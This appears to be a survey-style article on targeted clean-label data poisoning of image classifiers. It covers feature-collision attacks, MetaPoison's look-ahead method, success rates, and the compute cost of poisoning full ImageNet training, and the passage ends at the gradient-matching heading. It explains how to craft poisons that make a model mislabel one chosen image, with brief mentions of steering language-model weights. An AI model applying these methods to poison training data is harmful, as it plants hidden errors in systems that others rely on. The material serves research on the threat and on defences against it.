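# Targeted data poisoning of full ImageNet training: cost, success rates and the first demonstrations

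## Targeted poisoning and what an ImageNet training run involves

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model gives a chosen wrong label to one chosen test image and behaves normally on everything else. The standard large test for image classifiers is ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The question is whether an attacker who alters about one in a thousand of these images can control how a newly trained model labels one particular photograph.

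*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies luggage. An attacker wants the system to classify one particular bag as safe, and can change only a small part of the training set. The altered pictures look normal to people who inspect them. The trained system scores as usual on its validation images and works properly in service until that bag comes through. In one of the paper's ImageNet experiments, the target image is a photograph of an otter, and the adversarial class, which is the label the attacker wants the network to give it, is "Labrador retriever". The altered pictures all show Labrador retrievers and keep their correct labels, but a network trained on them classifies the otter as a Labrador.

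The attacker never alters the otter photograph itself, unlike in the better-known adversarial example, where the attacker alters a test image to fool a model already trained on clean data. A backdoor attack requires access to both training and test images. The attacker plants a pattern, often a small patch, in training images and later adds the same pattern (the trigger) to any test image they want the model to misclassify. This extra access lets the attacker target images they had not picked in advance, whereas a targeted poisoner must choose the photograph before training starts.

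Other poisoning attacks, called indiscriminate or availability attacks, try to make a model worse overall. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) reduced the accuracy of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of tiny images, from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of its training images. Anyone who evaluated that model would notice the drop, but average accuracy doesn't reveal a targeted attack, because it changes only one answer.

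### The terms of the attack

The attacks are clean-label, meaning that the poisons keep their correct labels and look nearly unchanged to a person. This matters because of how ImageNet was built. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset's builders gathered candidate pictures from image search engines and paid several online workers per picture to vote on whether it showed the object in question. Without such a check, the attacker could add the otter photograph under the wrong label. The workers would very likely reject that photograph, but they would accept a Labrador with faintly altered pixels because its label is correct.

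The perturbation bound ε keeps the alterations faint by limiting how much the attacker may change any pixel value, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker alters, and Geiping and colleagues usually keep it below 1%.

The victim is whoever unknowingly trains on the poisoned data, and the victim model is the model they produce. Training from scratch means starting from random weights and learning all of them from the data. In fine-tuning, the victim adjusts a network that somebody else has already trained, sometimes changing only its last layer. Fine-tuning makes the attack much easier, because the attacker knows most of the network's weights in advance and they change little during training.

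An attacker has no such fixed point when the victim trains from scratch, so they compute the poisons on a stand-in, called the surrogate model. How closely the surrogate matches the victim depends on what the attacker knows. Geiping and colleagues mostly assume a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its random initialisation, the order of its training images or the random crops and flips applied to them. In a black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the architecture either. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, instead give the attacker the clean training data, the architecture and the training scheme, because they want to measure the strongest possible threat. They note that attacks through surrogates are much less effective in the partly black-box case.

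In this literature, a targeted attack succeeds only if the trained victim model assigns the target image to the adversarial class. Any other misclassification counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of trained victim models for which the attack succeeds. The success criterion is more demanding on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because a random wrong guess has a 1 in 999 chance of being the adversarial class, compared with 1 in 9.

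### A training run inside an optimisation problem

Written as mathematics, the attacker's task is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested in another. In the notation of Geiping and colleagues, for a single target image:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

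Here F(x, θ) is the output of a network with weights θ for an image x, and the loss 𝓛 shrinks as the output gets closer to a given label. The N training images are x₁ to x_N, with labels y₁ to y_N. The attacker adds a perturbation Δᵢ to each image xᵢ. This perturbation is no larger than ε in any pixel, and it is zero for every image outside the poison budget. The target image is xᵗ and the adversarial class is yᵃᵈᵛ.

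The right-hand side is ordinary training, in which the victim looks for weights that fit all the images, including the poisons, to their correct labels. The left-hand side is the adversarial loss, which is low when the trained network gives the target the adversarial class. The attacker controls only the perturbations Δ and chooses them to minimise this loss, but Δ affects the loss only through θ(Δ), the weights produced by the victim's training run.

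The usual way to minimise anything in deep learning is to compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most, and to take a step that way. For this problem the attacker needs to know how the adversarial loss responds to each pixel of each poison. Training proceeds in steps, each of which moves the weights a little according to the gradient on one small batch of images. A changed pixel in a poison alters the step in which that poison turns up. The altered step leaves slightly different weights, from which every later step then starts. By the chain rule, the full gradient is a sum over all the steps of the run:

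$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{d\Delta}=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_{k+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial\theta_{k+1}}{\partial\Delta}$$

The second factor can be computed from step k alone. The first has to be computed backwards from the end of training through every step after k, so an exact answer requires differentiating through the whole run. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of steps at about 100,000 for its CIFAR-10 setting. Geiping and colleagues train their ImageNet victim models for 40 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128, which comes to about 400,000 steps.

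REPLAY, an algorithm from Engstrom and colleagues, computes exact gradients through a full training run for models with billions of parameters, which was long thought infeasible for deep networks. The naive method stores every intermediate result and, by their account, would need terabytes even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. REPLAY instead saves the state of training at a few points and re-runs stretches of it to recover the rest. For a run of T steps, it holds on the order of k·logₖ(T) saved states and runs the training 1 + logₖ(T) times, where the user picks k. With k = 10 and 400,000 steps, one gradient requires about 56 saved states and the equivalent of 6.6 training runs. Huang and colleagues update their poisons 60 times, and doing that with exact gradients on ImageNet would take the compute of around 400 training runs. The figure would be higher in practice, because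 differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times the work of the pass itself.

Engstrom and colleagues found that exact gradients through standard training routines are also often infinite and mostly useless for optimisation. They had to smooth the routine first, for instance by replacing one kind of pooling layer and shrinking the network's final outputs, which a poisoner cannot ask a victim to do. Their poisons, which were designed to lower accuracy, kept much of their effect on an unsmoothed CIFAR-10 network, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The researchers did not try to make a network misclassify a chosen image.

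The other difficulty, which would remain even if computing were free, is that REPLAY differentiates through one particular run with fixed initial weights, image order and random crops, while the victim will draw new ones. Huang and colleagues argue that using an exact gradient for a single initialisation overfits the poisons to that run. The attacker wants a low adversarial loss on average over all the runs the victim might carry out. A rough gradient that holds across many runs can achieve this better than an exact gradient for one, and the first successful from-scratch attack on CIFAR-10 looked only two training steps ahead.

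### One image in a thousand

Most work on poisoning uses CIFAR-10, and its numbers do not carry over directly to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. "Full ImageNet" in this literature means the training set of the 2012 recognition challenge, not the wider collection of 14 million pictures from which it came. Russakovsky and colleagues count 1,281,167 images in the training set, which had not changed by 2017, according to the challenge's page at ImageNet. The table compares the two datasets and gives a typical poison budget for each. The lower rows are calculated from the upper ones.

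| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Image size in training | 32 × 32 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Typical poison budget | 1% | 0.1% |
| Number of poisons | 500 | 1,281 |
| Poisons as a share of an average class | 10% | 100% |
| Batches of 128 per epoch | 391 | 10,010 |
| Batches with at least one poison | 72% | 12% |

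A poisoning budget of 0.1% on ImageNet is a smaller share of the training set than a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, but it can cover far more of a single class. The usual attack takes all its poisons from the adversarial class, so that poisoned images of Labradors pull an otter towards the label "Labrador retriever". On ImageNet, 0.1% is about 1,281 images, roughly the whole of an average class. Even 0.05%, about 640 images, is half of the largest classes and seven-eighths of the smallest. On CIFAR-10, 1% is only a tenth of the class.

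A poisoner who works within one class can therefore poison at most about 0.1% of ImageNet. Even a class of 1,300 images makes up only 0.101% of the set, and a class of 732 makes up 0.057%. Huang and colleagues noted this limit for any balanced set of 1,000 classes and suggested spreading the poisons over several classes to get around it. A budget of one image in a thousand amounts to about an entire class, far more than the few dozen dog pictures someone might contribute to a public collection.

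The limit also depends on the attacker replacing clean images with altered versions of them. Xu and colleagues observe that targeted attacks generally work this way, although a real attacker would more plausibly add images and have no control over the clean ones. They consider replacement notably easier because it removes clean data as well as adding poisons. The difference is small when the poisons are a tenth of a class but large at 0.1% of ImageNet, where replacement leaves almost no unaltered Labrador images in the training set. Adding the same number of poisons would leave every clean Labrador image in place and double the size of the class.

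The 1,281 poisons are still a very small part of ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the challenge's test images by hand and found five wrong labels, an error rate of about 0.3%. At the same rate, the training set would contain about 3,800 mislabelled photographs, three times the number of poisons, and networks still train well on it. Ordinary labelling errors are scattered over many classes and don't push the network towards any particular mistake. The poisons have correct labels, but the attacker has computed all of them to move the weights towards the same mistake.

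The poisons are also spread thinly across batches, because the victim reshuffles the images every epoch and the attacker cannot arrange for poisons to appear together. At a budget of 0.1%, only about 12% of batches of 128 images contain any poison (1 − 0.999^128), and at 0.05% the figure drops to 6%. At the 0.1% budget, about 94% of the poisoned batches hold exactly one poison, whose gradient the training step averages with those of 127 clean images. In an epoch of some 10,000 steps, roughly 8,800 use only clean data and do nothing to help the attacker. Repetition does help, since each poison appears once in every epoch, 40 times over the run, under a different random crop and in a different batch.

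## Poison Frogs and other feature-collision attacks

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to poison a whole deep network by tackling the bilevel problem directly. Its method, back-gradient optimisation, works out how a poison affects the trained weights by running training backwards. It starts from the final weights and undoes one gradient step at a time, adding up the poison's influence. This reconstructs the earlier weights, so the attacker doesn't have to store them.

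The attacker in these experiments could choose the poisons' labels and wanted more errors overall, not a particular label for one image. The test on a deep network with over 450,000 weights used 1,000 images of handwritten digits from three classes, and 10 poisons. The network's error rate hardly rose, while the same attack raised the error rate of logistic regression, a much simpler model, from 2% to 4.3%. Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms. They called this finding preliminary, and the evidence was limited to five random splits of the data, with poisons making up less than 1% of the training set. In the same paper, a small network for spam filtering reached an error rate of 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of its training data.

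A year later, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) avoided the bilevel problem. It assumed that the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network and that the attacker has a copy of that network.

### Colliding with the target

Most layers in an image classifier form a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers. The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of these numbers, called feature space. Two images that are close together in feature space usually get the same label, even if they look very different to a person.

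The attacker picks a base image b from the adversarial class and searches for a poison p that looks like b but has the features of the target image xᵗ:

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x^t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) denotes the features of an image x. The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space, the second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image, and β sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates between moving the poison's features towards the target's and moving its pixels back towards the base image's.

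Suppose the target is a fish and the adversarial class is "dog". The poison looks like a dog, so a human labels it "dog", but the pretrained network places it among the fish, right beside the target. When the victim trains the last layer, the boundary has to shift until the poison is on the dog side, and the target usually ends up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish on 900 images of each plus a single poison image. They repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack succeeded every time. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack also succeeded every time with pixel changes limited to ε = 2. An earlier method by Koh and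 Liang, based on influence functions, succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit all of them exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that an attacker cannot generally expect a 100% success rate when a victim adapts a pretrained network.

The victim trained only one layer, on two classes, on top of a frozen feature extractor, and the attacker knew all of the extractor's weights. The photographs and the extractor both came from ImageNet, but the extractor had been trained on clean data before the attack began, so this was not an attack on ImageNet training.

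### When the victim retrains every layer

In a second set of experiments, the victim retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10. The paper calls this "end-to-end training", but it was still fine-tuning, because the network started from pretrained weights and trained for 10 more epochs at a very low learning rate.

A single poison failed when retraining also updated the earlier layers. The attacker had altered a frog image so that its features collided with those of a target airplane. Retraining barely moved the boundary between the two classes, but it changed the earlier layers so that the poison's features returned to the frogs while the target's stayed with the airplanes. The collision had depended on flaws in those layers, and training on the correctly labelled poison corrected them.

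To make the poison and the target harder for the network to separate, Shafahi and colleagues overlaid the target on each base image at 30% opacity. They also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. With these changes, the attack made the network misclassify birds as dogs in about 60% of trials. For airplanes and frogs, it succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen targets, and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. In a test on one airplane, the attack failed when the researchers removed any one of the overlay, the variety of base images or the feature optimisation.

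The overlay makes it harder to call the attack clean-label. Where the target and the base differ by 100 brightness levels, a 30% overlay changes the pixel by 30 levels, nearly four times what a bound of ε = 8 allows. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a labeller who doesn't know the target would still see a frog, though they admit that the frog poisons don't always look clean. This fine-tuning attack failed when Huang and colleagues reran it without the overlay.

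Other details of the set-up also mattered. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the experiment with 50 poisons and randomly drawn classes, reached a success rate of 92%, and then changed one thing at a time. The rate fell to 51% when they trained the network with a more common optimiser and with random crops and flips, to 7% with a perturbation bound of ε = 8, and to 4% when the victim used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. Flipping the target image from left to right also cut it to 7%. The attack in this form would therefore be of little use for disguising a real object, which a camera never captures in exactly the same way twice.

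### Surrounding the target

Poison Frogs also requires the attacker to know the victim's feature extractor, since a poison that collides with the target in one network may lie far from it in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, relaxed this requirement with an attack called Convex Polytope. It uses several poisons p₁ to pₖ and tries to place the target anywhere inside the shape that they span in feature space:

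$$f(x^t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1$$

If this holds, any linear last layer that assigns all the poisons to the adversarial class must also assign the target to it. The difference between the adversarial class's score and any other class's score is a linear function of the features, plus a constant. This difference is positive at every poison, so it is also positive at any weighted average of them. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the shape, some linear classifier assigns all the poisons, but not the target, to the adversarial class.

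Zhu and colleagues computed five poisons jointly on 18 surrogate models and placed them among 500 fine-tuning images from CIFAR-10, with a generous perturbation bound of about ε = 25. When the victim retrained only the last layer, their Convex Polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most networks, while plain feature collision never passed 50%. When the victim retrained every layer, Convex Polytope almost never succeeded. They suggest that a network that generalises well learns to tell the poisons from the target. Surrounding the target at several depths of the network, instead of only at the last feature layer, raised success rates above 60%, at least against architectures found among the surrogates. These victims also started from pretrained weights.

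Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that Convex Polytope stops improving once the target is just inside the shape. The target therefore tends to sit near the edge, where a small difference between networks can push it out. Their attack gives every poison the same weight, 1/k, which puts the target at the centre and removes the slowest step of the computation. When the victim retrained every layer, their best version raised the average success rate by about 27 percentage points over Convex Polytope and cut the computing time from 1,180 minutes to 98. To handle changes in camera view, they also aimed the poisons at the average features of five photographs of a car taken from different angles. When the victim retrained only the last layer, this raised success on unseen angles by over 16 points, to nearly 50%.

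### Training from scratch

All three attacks assume that the victim's features will stay close to those the attacker used. When the victim trains from scratch, the network learns its features during the run, partly from the poisons themselves, and these features may end up quite different from those of the attacker's surrogate model. The victim also trains on the correctly labelled poisons in every epoch, often 40 to 200 times in all. This gives the network far more time to separate them from the target than the 10 epochs of fine-tuning that were enough to make a single poison frog fail.

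Huang and colleagues tried feature collision against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with dog poisons and bird targets, and recorded a success rate of 0% at every poison budget. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the method, since two of them, W. Ronny Huang and Tom Goldstein, were also authors of *Poison Frogs!*

Geiping and colleagues put the objectives of Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope into their own attack framework and found that both worked far better on a shallow network than on ResNet-18. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 80 victim models for each test (eight for each of ten targets). On ResNet-18, Poison Frogs succeeded in one of the 80 runs (1.25%) and Bullseye Polytope in three (3.75%). On a six-layer network, the rates were 52.5% and 78.75%. The shallow network may have less capacity to pull the poisons away from the target, but its tests also allowed larger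 perturbations (ε = 32, compared with 16 for ResNet-18), which may account for part of the gap.

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed a benchmark that removes this kind of difference. Every attack gets the same randomly drawn targets and base images and the same bound of ε = 8, which rules out a 30% overlay. In the fine-tuning track, the victim freezes a pretrained feature extractor and trains a new last layer on different data; the attacker either knows the extractor or must use a different one. In the from-scratch track for CIFAR-10, the attacker computes 500 poisons, 1% of the data, on a ResNet-18. The score is an average over 100 trials and three victim architectures, with each victim trained for 200 epochs with random crops and flips. A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes of small images.

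| Success rate | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frozen extractor, known | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, frozen extractor, unknown | 7% | 7% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 1.33% | 0.67% | 2.33% |
| TinyImageNet, frozen extractor, known | 49% | 14% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, frozen extractor, unknown | 2% | 1% | 10.5% |
| TinyImageNet, from scratch | 4% | 0% | 44% |

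On CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope's success rate drops from 85% against a known, frozen feature extractor to 2.33% when the victim model is trained from scratch, although the poisons make up 1% of the training data in both cases. The two backdoor attacks in the benchmark, one of them Hidden Trigger Backdoor, also stay below 3% in from-scratch training. Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, reaches 26%.

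Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet does not fit the pattern. Gradient matching reached 32%, but each attack had only 25 trials, so they succeeded 11 and 8 times, too small a difference to rank them. Eleven successes are still far too many to attribute to chance. Aghakhani and colleagues call the result interesting because they designed the attack for fine-tuning, but they do not explain it. The attack may have worked because the 250 poisons cover half of a TinyImageNet class, compared with a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class. The victim network also reached only about 59% accuracy on clean test images, which may have helped, since Zhu and colleagues found networks that generalise less well easier to poison. Neither reason explains why the other two feature-collision attacks did so badly under the same conditions.

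It is hard to predict from an attack's results on one dataset how it will do on another. In fine-tuning experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison budget at 1% while they increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while Poison Frogs' rose from 46% to 78%.

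## MetaPoison: success from scratch on CIFAR-10, at a high cost

Feature collision fails against networks trained from scratch because the attacker has no fixed features to target. In 2020, Huang and colleagues went back to the bilevel problem and solved it approximately. Their attack, MetaPoison, was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. It worked on CIFAR-10, but required so much computation that attacking ImageNet seemed impractical.

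### Looking two steps ahead

The attacker takes a partly trained surrogate model with weights θ₀ and trains it for two more steps on data that includes the current poisons. They then measure the adversarial loss at the resulting weights, θ₂, and adjust the poisons to lower it:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_0,\Delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_1,\Delta),\qquad \Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\beta\,\nabla_\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

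As before, Δ stands for the perturbations. The step sizes are α for the surrogate's training and β for the poisons. Applying the chain rule to the two training steps gives the gradient for the poisons:

$$\nabla_\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)=-\alpha\,\big[G_1+(I-\alpha H_1)\,G_0\big]^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

G₀ and G₁ describe how the training gradients at θ₀ and θ₁ change when the poisons' pixels change. H₁ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ₁, and I is the identity matrix. The G₁ term is the poisons' direct effect on the later step. The G₀ term is their effect on the earlier step, corrected because the later step can undo the resulting change in the weights or add to it. A single-step look-ahead would leave out this correction.

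Two steps are very few when the victim will take about 100,000, but Huang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why they can be enough. Shaban and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the look-ahead short shrinks exponentially as the look-ahead gets longer. Maclaurin and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that numerical errors grow with every step. Most of the useful signal therefore comes from the first few steps, and later ones may distort it. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where poisons made with one step were clearly worse, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve gave a slight improvement. Muñoz-González and colleagues had used 60 to 200 steps in their attack on deep networks.

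An attacker cannot tell from the surrogate networks alone how well the poisons will work. Huang and colleagues use an adversarial loss that drops below zero exactly when the network gives the target the adversarial class. In a test with poisoned frogs and a target airplane, at a budget of 10%, the surrogates' loss after two steps of training on the poisons fell from about 9 to about 4 as the poisons were updated, and then stayed there. Two steps were therefore not enough to make a surrogate mislabel the airplane. Networks trained in full on these poisons did classify it as a frog, because the same small effect recurred throughout training. The poisons also kept getting more effective for up to 200 updates, although the loss on the surrogates had levelled off after about 25.

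### Why one surrogate is not enough

Poisons computed on a single surrogate overfit to that network's weights at that point in its training. They lower the adversarial loss for those weights but have little effect on a network with a different random initialization, or on the same network ten epochs later.

MetaPoison therefore averages the adversarial loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from untrained to 23 epochs. After each update to the poisons, every surrogate trains on clean data for one more epoch. When a surrogate reaches the last stage, it restarts from new random weights. Roughly one surrogate restarts at every update, so 60 updates optimise the poisons against some 80 different initialisations.

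Poisons made with one surrogate were ineffective in the from-scratch tests. Success rose with the number of surrogates and levelled off at around 24. The evidence that restarting the surrogates helps is weaker. Over 100 victim training runs, the success rate was 60% with restarts and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues used the two class pairs from Poison Frogs, making poisons from dogs to attack birds and from frogs to attack airplanes. For each pair, they took the first ten images of the target class in the CIFAR-10 test set and computed a separate set of poisons for each image. They then trained six victim models per target for 200 epochs, each from different random initial weights, which gave 60 results per pair.

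At a poison budget of 1%, or 500 images, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of runs, depending on the class pair and the architecture. ResNet20, a 20-layer network, labelled the target bird a dog in 72% of runs, or about 43 of 60. Success fell most sharply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, though the attack still worked sometimes at 0.01%, or five images. Even a single altered dog image occasionally made ResNet20 misclassify the target. The poisons had little effect on overall accuracy except at a budget of 10%.

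Huang and colleagues computed 5,000 poisons together, the whole of a CIFAR-10 class, and used subsets of them for the smaller budgets. In a separate test on one bird, 500 poisons drawn from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 computed on their own, so the reported rates at 1% may be somewhat higher than an attacker would get by computing only 500. The poisoned images could also differ from the originals by more than ε = 8 implies, because the attack slightly shifted each image's colours before adding the pixel changes.

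The victim networks were trained without random crops, flips or weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights). ResNet20 reached only about 80% accuracy on clean images. When Huang and colleagues added crops and flips while training a six-layer victim network, the success rate dropped slightly. Poisons computed on ResNet20 also worked more than 70% of the time on the other two architectures tested, and less often on Google's Cloud AutoML service, whose architecture the attackers didn't know.

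Geiping and colleagues later reran the original MetaPoison code with larger networks and a more realistic training recipe. At the same 1% budget, with ten random targets, the attack succeeded in 42.5% of runs on ResNet-18 and 35% on a six-layer network. They allowed larger pixel changes (ε = 16) but kept settings that Huang and colleagues had tuned for ε = 8, and note that better tuning might have helped.

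Huang and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer's features during a successful from-scratch run with 50 poisons. The network gradually learned to separate the two classes, but the target drifted from its own class towards the poisons' class over the 200 epochs. This suggests that MetaPoison does not work by making the poisons resemble the target. Training curves for another target bird showed a similar drift. The adversarial loss rose to about 12 in 72 networks trained on clean data and fell to about −6 in 72 networks trained with 5% of the data poisoned. With 0.5% poisoned, it hovered around zero, so small differences between runs decided whether the attack succeeded.

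### Spreading the poisons over many classes

The steep drop in success below 1% may not carry over to ImageNet, where the same share means about 26 times as many images. If it does, an attacker has to poison several classes at once, since a single class makes up only about 0.1% of the training set. Feature collision cannot do this, because a poison can only pull the target towards its own label. MetaPoison can use images from any class, because the attacker chooses the adversarial class in the loss and the optimisation finds changes to the images that push the target towards it.

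Huang and colleagues tested this with a budget of 10%, spread evenly over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that each class contained 500 poisons. They tried to give target birds each of the nine wrong labels and trained 60 victim models per label. On average, 40% to 50% of the models gave the intended label. Altered images of frogs and trucks can therefore help make a model label a bird as an airplane, but the attack used ten times as many poisons as the single-class version with a 1% budget and was no more successful. On ImageNet, a 10% budget would mean altering about 128,000 photographs.

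### Two counts of the cost

Huang and colleagues count 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, less than half the 12,000 reported for Poison Frogs. Computing 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took them about 6 GPU-hours, or 5 with surrogates trained in advance. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the same procedure takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training.

| | Passes per poison | Epochs of training |
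|---|---|---|
| Steps per surrogate and update | 2 | 3 |
| Factor for differentiating through the steps | 2 | 2 |
| Updates to the poisons | 60 | 60 |
| Surrogate models | 24 | 24 |
| Product | 5,760 | 8,640 |
| Training the surrogates beforehand | left out | 253 |
| Total | 5,760 | 8,893 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the units. Each poison goes through the network with clean images, because its effect on a training step depends on the clean images in the same batch. At a 1% budget, a batch of 125 images contains 1.25 poisons on average, so updating all 500 poisons once takes 400 batches, which is the entire training set. Therefore, 5,760 passes per poison amount to 5,760 epochs.

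Geiping and colleagues also count the epoch of clean training that each surrogate goes through after every update. They apply the factor of two to this training as well, which adds 2,880 epochs, although the attacker does not differentiate through it. Counting it once would reduce the product to 7,200. Their figure of 253 epochs for the initial training should be 276, the sum of the numbers from 0 to 23. The cost is still high with both corrections. If 8,893 epochs took 6 hours, each took about 2.4 seconds, which is plausible for a small network and tiny images.

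The count in epochs shows why the attack becomes so expensive on a larger dataset:

$$\text{cost}\approx E\cdot N\cdot c$$

E is the number of epochs (about 8,900 with these settings), N is the number of training images, and c is the compute needed for one forward and backward pass on one image. ImageNet has 25.6 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each has 49 times as many pixels, so one epoch involves about 1,250 times as many pixels. A smaller poison budget does not reduce the compute, because the number of batches stays the same and each batch just contains fewer poisons on average.

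Based on their count, Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet with MetaPoison to make a ResNet-18 misclassify one photograph would take over 500 GPU-days on their hardware, mostly GeForce RTX 2080 Ti cards. That is about 81 minutes per epoch, and as much compute as about 220 victim training runs of 40 epochs each. Nobody ran the attack. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that caching and parallel computing could reduce the burden. If the work divided perfectly over 100 cards, it would take five days, which is a lot of compute for a university group but feasible for a large company.

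It is also unknown whether the attack would succeed on ImageNet with the settings chosen for CIFAR-10. The closest test used about 2,000 ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish. One poisoned dog photograph was enough to make a network mislabel each of ten target fish, but Huang and colleagues retrained only the last layer.

### Differentiating through training since 2025

Work from 2025 and 2026 has made it much easier to differentiate through long training runs, but its poisoning experiments on images use CIFAR-10, and none attacks full ImageNet training. REPLAY, the exact method of Engstrom and colleagues, removes the need for a short look-ahead but does not reduce the compute an attack requires. It needs as much compute as around 400 ImageNet training runs, nearly twice the projection for MetaPoison.

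In their CIFAR-10 attack, which lowered overall accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues dealt with overfitting by training a new network from random weights on reshuffled data for every update to the poisons, much as Huang and colleagues had. They also used exact gradients at a scale closer to ImageNet's, to select training data for CLIP, a model that learns from images and captions. That run processed 12.8 million examples, but they calculated only the effect of adding data at step 2,800 of 3,125, so the gradient had to pass through just the last tenth of the run.

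Much of the later work is about which training examples influenced a prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed this influence exactly for one training run with a fixed initialisation and data order. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that whether such estimates are valid depends on the training recipe, which a poisoner does not control. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed to estimate influence on many test images at once. This reduction is little help to a poisoner with one target, who has to compute a new gradient every time the poisons change.

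Where models are large, researchers still shorten the look-ahead. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a method that weights training examples by differentiating through segments of a run instead of the whole run. *NoiseRater* (2026) uses ImageNet to train a network that rates the random noise used in training an image generator. Each extra step of look-ahead added about 3 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which are much faster than the cards Geiping and colleagues used. Long look-aheads also made the training unstable.

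Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) found a case where looking further ahead did help. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, they trained a text generator to write articles that would leave a chosen pattern in the weights of GPT-2, a small language model, when it was trained on them. Only a look-ahead of 96 steps reproduced the pattern perfectly. However, GPT-2 always started from the same pretrained weights, so the articles did not have to work across unknown initialisations, as MetaPoison's poisons do. For a larger model, the researchers had the computing resources for only one step.

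Exact gradients can produce training images that work on networks other than the surrogate. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports this for canaries, examples that auditors add to training data to measure how much a model reveals about that data. Canaries computed on a small network worked better than ordinary ones on larger networks, including some trained from scratch. But auditors want to detect whether the canaries were in the training data, not to change how the model labels another image.

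An attack needs less computation if it avoids differentiating through training steps. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this with influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the training data would shift the final weights. On CIFAR-10, they found that subtle edits to 0.2% of the training data could rival inserting openly poisoned examples. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), however, the method changes behaviour reliably only in vision tasks, and its effects on transformers and language models fade as training continues.

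## How gradient matching works and what it costs

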